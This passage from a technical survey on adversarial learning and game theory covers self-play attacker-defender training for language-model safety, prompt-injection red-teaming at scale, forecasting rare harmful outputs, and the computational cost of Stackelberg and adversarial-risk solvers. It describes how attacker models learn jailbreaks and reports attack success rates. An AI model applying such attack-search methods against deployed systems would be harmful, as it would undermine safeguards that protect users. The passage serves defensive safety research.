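In Chicken, minimax-Q would always yield, because yielding guarantees at least −2, so it would miss the payoff of 1 that the level-1 learner got against an ordinary Q-learner. Nash-Q would have to choose among three equilibria, which give the defender 1, −2, or −2/3 if both sides randomise. The two players might prepare for different equilibria, as in the Nash prediction games.

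Gallego and colleagues did not test their method against minimax-Q or Nash-Q, which they think rely too heavily on common knowledge or exactly opposed interests. Their experiments therefore show the value of modelling an opponent, but not how their method compares with methods that learn an equilibrium.

### Self-play between language models

A language model has too many possible prompts and responses to list in a table. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead train one model to play both attacker and defender. The model rewrites harmful and harmless requests as the attacker, then answers them as the defender without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model scores the outcome, and the attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The harmless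 requests discourage the defender from refusing everything.

If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the judge's score, the idealised objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_A,\ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the two sides' policies. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. If some prompt got an unsafe response, the attacker could always send it and hold her to −1. But she could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

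The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. The proof also assumes a fixed response to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their responses. With sampling, the argument limits only the average score. Suppose a helpful, safe answer scores 0.5, an unsafe one scores −1, and the attacker can keep the defender's score at 0 with other prompts. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer a quarter of the time and a helpful, safe one otherwise, the defender averages 0.125 on it. The attacker would then have no reason to send that prompt, and the unsafe answers could persist at equilibrium.

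*MAGIC* (2026) comes closer to ruling out a defender that mixes in unsafe answers. It treats the game as sequential and trains the defender towards a best response to each prompt separately. A defender that gave a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends at equilibrium, would have no reason to mix in unsafe answers.

Liu and colleagues trained five models. The table compares the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, with those for the original model and a model trained on a fixed set of attacks.

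| Measure | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play also helped against attacks that adapt to the model. The success rate of PAIR, one such attack, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. A method that attacks over several turns of conversation was harder to stop. It succeeded on 38 of 50 harmful requests before training and 33 afterwards. The trained model still fails on 37% of one test set, so it is far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

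### Separate models and opposed interests

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They train the attacker and defender separately because a model that can produce harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can also win by making the defender produce gibberish, so they instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

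Each side also pays a penalty for moving away from its starting model. The defender maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[R_D-\beta\log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $R_D$ is her reward, $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The attacker has a similar objective with his own reward. Paulus and colleagues show that the game has exactly one equilibrium if each side can set its response to every input independently, which a real neural network cannot.

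They argue that the defender's best response to each prompt is the same whatever the attacker's policy. This holds only if the prompt reveals whether the request behind it is harmful. If the same prompt could come from either a harmful or a harmless request, the defender's best response would depend on how often the attacker sends each, as with the spam filter that accounts for possible originals.

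The unique equilibrium also allows rare failures, because the penalty makes the defender's best policy proportional to

$$\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_D/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for a safe answer than for a harmful one. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in training, the chance of a harmful answer falls to about 1 in 50,000.

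For Qwen2.5-7B, the new method had much lower attack success rates than Liu and colleagues' model on most tests.

| Test | Original | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| PAIR, adaptive | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| GCG, adaptive | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

As a side effect, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell slightly, from 100% to 94.4%. For Llama3.1-8B, that share fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

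The new game accounts for only part of the improvement. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against a version that kept the separate models and new rewards but used a training algorithm closer to Liu and colleagues'. With the full method, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time when the attacker did not learn, and 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing pairs. The judge's scoring method therefore mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

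### A population of defenders

An attacker who trains against one defender may keep repeating the attacks that work on it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that joint training can be effective but tends to reduce the variety of attacks, which may leave the defender exposed to unfamiliar ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender.

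In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe self-play at OpenAI on the scale of a large production training run. They focus mainly on prompt injection, which uses untrusted text meant to override the instructions a model should follow. In early tests with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team therefore trained it against many defenders, which rewarded it for finding each one's weaknesses. The attacker in effect had to learn which type of opponent it faced, like the defender with several models in the box game.

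In a smaller controlled run, later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, old tricks kept becoming useful again.

OpenAI used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios held out from training, the attacker's average success rate against this model was below 4% per attempt, but a real attacker could try many times. The same attacker had generated the training attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about opponents with a different approach. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a separate collection written by people, although they had designed those attacks for older models.

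### Treating queries as random

Self-play searches for prompts that make a model fail but does not estimate how often such prompts will arrive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this second problem. They treat user queries as independent draws from one distribution and estimate, for each query $x_i$, the probability $p_i$ that the model's response shows some harmful behaviour. The probability of at least one harmful response to $n$ queries is

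$$1-\prod_{i=1}^n(1-p_i).$$

If each query had a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful response, 100,000 queries would have an 86% chance of producing at least one. A test with 1,000 queries would probably find none.

In practice, a few queries are far riskier than the rest, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest ones in a small test. They convert each query's probability $p_i$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p_i)$. Under fairly general conditions, the score exceeded by one query in $n$ grows roughly linearly with $\log n$. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger $n$.

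The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

These forecasts assume that the distribution of queries stays the same and that users who seek harmful information do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Their forecast corresponds to a fixed $p(a)$, whereas an attacker who searches can find the riskiest queries much sooner than random sampling would. But Jones and colleagues also point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss failures if it covers the wrong queries.

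None of these works is a full adversarial risk analysis of a language model, which would combine the risk from random queries with a forecast of what strategic attackers would do under each defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random queries have a 10% chance of producing a harmful output during a month, and that a determined attacker has a 50% chance of appearing and, if he appears, a 60% chance of succeeding. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 37%. Eliminating every failure on random queries, which would look like the better defence if only those queries were counted, would lower the total to 30%, while halving the attacker's success rate would lower it to 23.5%.

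## The cost of computing each solution

In both formulations, the defender has to work out what the attacker would do. If she knows his payoffs, she solves his problem once for each defence she considers. In ARA, she repeats this for every draw of his payoffs and beliefs.

### One optimisation inside another

A Stackelberg leader's optimisation problem contains the attacker's optimisation problem. Such nested problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them in time that grows polynomially with their size.

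The attacker's problem can also be hard to solve. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that, for a common type of neural network, it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed change to an input would fool the network. This difficulty affects ARA, the minimax rule and the Stackelberg game equally, since all three require searching for the attacker's best change.

These results are about the worst case, and some games are much easier. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, study a linear model with squared losses. As in the earlier regression game, the attacker pulls the prediction for item $i$ towards a target $z_i$, but $\gamma$ is now the price he pays per unit of squared change. His best response moves the prediction from $w^\top x_i$ to

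$$\frac{\alpha z_i+w^\top x_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

This formula replaces the inner problem, but the weights now appear in the denominator too. Wang and colleagues therefore switch to the variables

$$\tilde w=\frac{2w}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)},\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

In these variables, the defender has an ordinary least-squares problem with the extra condition that the solution lie on the sphere $\lVert\tilde w\rVert^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$. Fast methods can find the global optimum in time roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the data. The best earlier method needed a slow matrix decomposition before solving a second-order cone program, a standard kind of convex problem.

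Wei and colleagues' 2026 algorithm also works on the sphere. It factorises one matrix at the start and reuses the result at every step. The table shows times in seconds for a dataset of 5,000 items with 10,000 features, in which only one entry in 10,000 is nonzero.

| Solver | Test by Wang and colleagues | Test by Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cone program | 49.9 | 12.2 |
| Earlier spherical solver | 0.009 | 0.653 |
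| New spherical solver | – | 0.085 |

Both spherical solvers are far faster than the cone program, but it is unclear which is faster. The computer in the second test solved the cone program four times as fast as the one in the first, but took about 70 times as long with the earlier spherical solver, so the two tests probably ran that solver differently. Even in the test by Wei and colleagues, the earlier solver was faster on the largest datasets with more items than features.

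### Following the attacker's gradient

Most games have no such formula. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) approximates the attacker's best response by taking $T$ gradient steps on his utility, then calculates how this approximate response would change if the defender changed her choice.

In a one-dimensional version of their test problem, she picks a number $d$, he picks $a$, and their utilities are

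$$u_D=-(7d+a^2),\qquad u_A=-3(a-d)^2.$$

The attacker always copies the defender's choice $d$, so her best choice is $-3.5$. Suppose she simulates him with steps of size 0.1, starting from 0. After one step the simulated attacker has reached only $0.6d$, and if she stopped there she would choose about $-9.7$. With three steps she would choose $-4.0$, and with ten she would be within 0.001 of $-3.5$. If she stops the simulation too early, she prepares for an attacker who responds less than the real one does.

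There are two ways to compute the gradient. The backward method stores all $T$ versions of the attack and then works back through them. Its running time hardly depends on how many values the attacker controls, but it needs $T$ times as much memory. The forward method updates the derivatives as it goes and stores only the current attack, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of values the attacker controls.

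In a test on wine ratings, the attacker could change 11 measurements on each of about 3,260 wines, or roughly 36,000 numbers. That was too many for the forward method. The backward method trained the defender's model in 132 seconds on average.

The method assumes that the attacker has exactly one best response to each defence and that following his gradient leads to it. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, and neither does a spammer who must choose whole words. In such cases the method may still find a useful defence, but it isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

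### Counting simulated attackers

When the expected utilities have no formula, the defender can estimate them by simulation. Suppose she has $n_D$ defences and he has $n_A$ attacks. Ekin and colleagues count the random samples that plain Monte Carlo simulation needs when she knows his payoffs:

$$n_D\,(n_A Q+P).$$

For each defence, she draws $Q$ outcomes of each attack to estimate his expected utility. Once she has found his best response, she draws $P$ outcomes to estimate her own. If she doesn't know his payoffs, the count becomes

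$$n_D\,\big[K(n_A Q+2)+2P\big].$$

The defender now simulates $K$ attackers for each defence. The 2 inside the inner brackets is there because each attacker requires two draws, one of his utilities and one of his probabilities. The term $P$ doubles because each sample of the defender's own result requires drawing both an attack and an outcome.

With ten defences, two attacks, and $Q$, $P$ and $K$ each set to 1,000, the first formula gives 30,000 samples and the second about 20 million. The difference is smaller when calculation can replace some of the sampling. In the toy problem, the spammer disguises his mail whenever $c$ is below a known threshold, so the defender can calculate the probability of disguise from her range for $c$ without simulating any attackers.

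### Sampling decisions and outcomes together

Plain Monte Carlo spends as much effort on bad defences as on good ones. Augmented probability simulation avoids this by treating the defender's decision as if it were random too. It samples decisions $d$ and outcomes $s$ together from an artificial distribution,

$$\pi(d,s)\;\propto\;u_D(d,s)\,p_D(s\mid d).$$

The utilities must be positive, which she can ensure by adding the same constant to all of them. Summing over the outcomes shows that each decision appears with a frequency proportional to its expected utility, so the best decision is the most frequent one.

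In the toy problem with $c$ spread evenly between 3 and 8, let her utility be 11 minus her loss. The expected utilities are 5.8 for the lenient filter, 7.2 for the medium one and 5 for the strict one. The three filters therefore make up about 32%, 40% and 28% of the samples.

She obtains the samples by a random walk. At each step she proposes another filter, draws the spammer's response to it, and compares the resulting utility with the current one. She moves if the new utility is higher, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the new utility divided by the current one. For example, if she is at the medium filter with plain spam, worth 8, and the proposal is the lenient filter with disguised spam, worth 1, she moves with probability 1/8.

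Distinguishing a share of 40% from one of 32% can take many samples. Ekin and colleagues therefore draw $H$ outcomes at each step instead of one, which raises the expected utilities to the power $H$. With $H=10$, the medium filter's share rises from 40% to 88%.

To find the attacker's response, the defender runs a similar walk through his possible attacks. With $N$ steps in her walk and $M$ in his, and without the extra draws for $H$, the sample counts are

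$$N(2M+3)+2M+2\ \text{ (known payoffs)},\qquad N(2M+5)+2M+4\ \text{ (unknown payoffs)}.$$

Neither formula contains the number of defences or attacks. Unknown attacker payoffs can require much more computation, although the formulas barely reflect this. A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can store his best response to each defence and reuse it whenever she returns to that defence. If she doesn't know them, she needs a new simulated attacker at every step. With ten defences and 1,000 steps, she solves the attacker's problem at most ten times if she knows his payoffs and about 1,000 times if she doesn't.

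Ekin and colleagues timed both methods on a game with known payoffs, in which each side chooses what share of its resources to spend on defending or attacking a server. Plain Monte Carlo had to divide these shares into a grid. They required both methods to find the right answer in 90% of runs.

| Precision | Grid points for each side | Plain Monte Carlo | Augmented simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.007 s | 0.240 s |
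| 0.01 | 101 | 13.479 s | 2.461 s |

Plain Monte Carlo was 34 times faster on the coarse grid, but augmented simulation was more than five times faster on the fine one. Most of this reversal is due to the number of samples each method drew. On the coarse grid, plain Monte Carlo drew 1,000 outcomes for each of 11 defences to estimate the defender's utility, while augmented simulation took 60 steps with 900 outcomes each. On the fine grid, plain Monte Carlo drew about 72 million samples in total, and augmented simulation drew about 1.8 million.

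The time for plain Monte Carlo rose about 1,900-fold between the two rows, though Ekin and colleagues report a 200-fold increase. At a precision of 0.001, plain Monte Carlo gave no stable answer even with 10 million outcomes per defence.

The defender may not need such precision. Neighbouring defences were hard to rank with plain Monte Carlo because their expected utilities were nearly equal, so she loses little expected utility by choosing the wrong neighbour. Augmented simulation is more useful when she has many options that differ substantially, or when a grid would be too large to list.

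### The spam filter

The computation required by the ARA spam filter of Naveiro and colleagues grows quickly with the range of attacks the defender allows for. The list of possible original messages has up to $2^n$ entries if the spammer can change any of $n$ words, but only on the order of $n^k$ if he can insert at most $k$ words.

The computation needed to classify one message is $K$ times the number of possible originals times the computation needed to solve the spammer's problem once. The last factor also grows, because the spammer has more attacks to compare. The table extends the earlier count for a message with 10 of the filter's 54 words, again with $K=1{,}000$.

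| Words he may insert | Possible originals | Evaluations of his expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 505,000 |
| Up to 2 | 56 | 60 million |
| Any number | 1,024 | $10^{21}$ |

Allowing a second word multiplies the computation needed to run the filter by about 120. If the defender knew the spammer's payoffs and beliefs, she would need only one simulated spammer for each original instead of 1,000, so every number in the last column would be 1,000 times smaller.

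The defender can save time by simulating attacks on only some of the originals. If she drew them at random from all spam, hardly any would be messages that the spammer could have turned into the one she received. Importance sampling draws only from the possible originals, in proportion to how common each is among spam, and corrects for this by multiplying by their total probability:

$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_D(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\;\approx\;\frac{P(\mathcal X'\mid\text{spam})}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N p_D(x_j\to x').$$

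She still needs the total probability of the whole set, but adding up these probabilities is quick compared with simulating thousands of spammers.

Early stopping saves more time. The filter blocks a message if the sum exceeds a threshold, so the defender doesn't need the sum's exact value. After each draw, she blocks the message and stops if her estimate is above the threshold by at least twice the estimate's estimated standard deviation. In the earlier example with "prize" and "meeting", the threshold is 0.003 and the sum is 0.00515. About 93% of the draws would be the "prize" email, and each of these contributes 0.00535, so a few draws would often be enough. She never stops early to deliver a message, so legitimate mail always takes the full number of draws.

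Naveiro and colleagues measured the combined effect on the one-word test.

| Share of originals sampled | Accuracy | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without early stopping | 0.919 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| 50% | 0.905 | 2.00 | 5.30 |
| 25% | 0.885 | 3.69 | 6.20 |

The median speed-up follows the number of draws, while early stopping on some messages raises the mean. But the mean exaggerates the total time saved. If two messages used to take equally long, and one now takes half as long and the other a tenth as long, the mean speed-up is 6, but the two together finish only 3.3 times as fast.

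The loss of accuracy comes mostly from missed spam. When the filter sampled a tenth of the originals, it missed 37% of the spam instead of 18%, but it blocked slightly less legitimate mail. The simulated spammers are independent, so the defender can also divide the work among processors. On 16 cores, with half the originals and no early stopping, the mean speed-up was 4.9.

Approximate Bayesian computation also needs new simulations for each input, whereas training on simulated attacks moves that cost to the training stage.

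### Many targets

The defender's choice can also have many dimensions. El-Amine studies a commander who divides her forces among several battlefields in steps of 10%, knowing that her opponent will see the division and respond. The commander doesn't know how much her opponent values each battlefield.

Each side can divide its resources in 11 ways with two battlefields and 1,001 ways with five. A full numerical solution needs over a million computations for two battlefields and about $10^{16}$ for five, partly because El-Amine simulates $10^n$ opponents for $n$ battlefields. The sampling error of an estimated probability depends on the number of draws, not on how many payoffs are unknown, so 1,000 opponents might also be enough for five battlefields, which would reduce the total 100-fold.

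El-Amine's algorithm, based on a method called optimal computing budget allocation, first tries every division a few times, then concentrates on those that might be the best. If $\mu_b$ is the highest average utility so far, and division $i$ has average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the number of samples $N_i$ for each division other than the leader follows the rule

$$N_i\;\propto\;\frac{\sigma_i^2}{(\mu_b-\mu_i)^2}.$$

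If two divisions have the same spread and one is half as far behind the leader as the other, it gets four times as many samples. The algorithm uses the same rule to solve the opponent's problem for each draw of his values, and it repeats the whole search until one division has won often enough.

| Battlefields | Exact solution with the help of formulas | El-Amine's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
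| 3 | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 5 | 43 days | 44 hours |

El-Amine's algorithm found the best division in all four cases. The exact solution relied on formulas that are unavailable for most real problems. Computing it without them took 26 minutes for two battlefields and was impractical for three. A simpler search, which changed one part of the division at a time and restarted from random points, took 56 hours for four battlefields. El-Amine's algorithm still has to try every division at least a few times, so it only delays the point at which the problem becomes too large to solve.

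### Which formulation costs less

If the defender moves first and solves both models with the same method, a game with known payoffs takes less computation than ARA because it needs one simulated attacker instead of $K$. A Bayesian game doesn't have this advantage, because the defender must solve the attacker's problem for each of his possible types. The difference between the game with known payoffs and ARA shrinks if a formula gives the attack probabilities, or if she has few defences and can calculate the forecast for each one in advance.

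Solving the game takes less computation than an ARA only if the defender trusts the payoffs. Ekin and colleagues had to solve the ten-protocol game another 10,000 times to check its solution. A defender who checks her solution this thoroughly does more computation than one who runs an ARA with 1,000 draws, and she still has to decide what to do if the answers differ.

When both sides move at once, either the decision-theoretic or the game-theoretic model can take less computation. If the defender can forecast the attack from past records, she only has to solve her own problem, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium requires solving both sides' problems. But if she models what the attacker expects her to do, she has to simulate defenders within each simulated attacker. With 1,000 new draws at each level, she has to simulate a million defenders, and a third level would require a billion simulations.

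How often the defender has to run the computation also matters. A Stackelberg prediction game can take hours to solve, but the resulting linear filter scores each message almost instantly. The ARA spam filter trains as quickly as naive Bayes but repeats its simulation for every message. For a provider with millions of messages a day, a slow calculation before deployment may take much less total computing time than a fast one repeated for each message.
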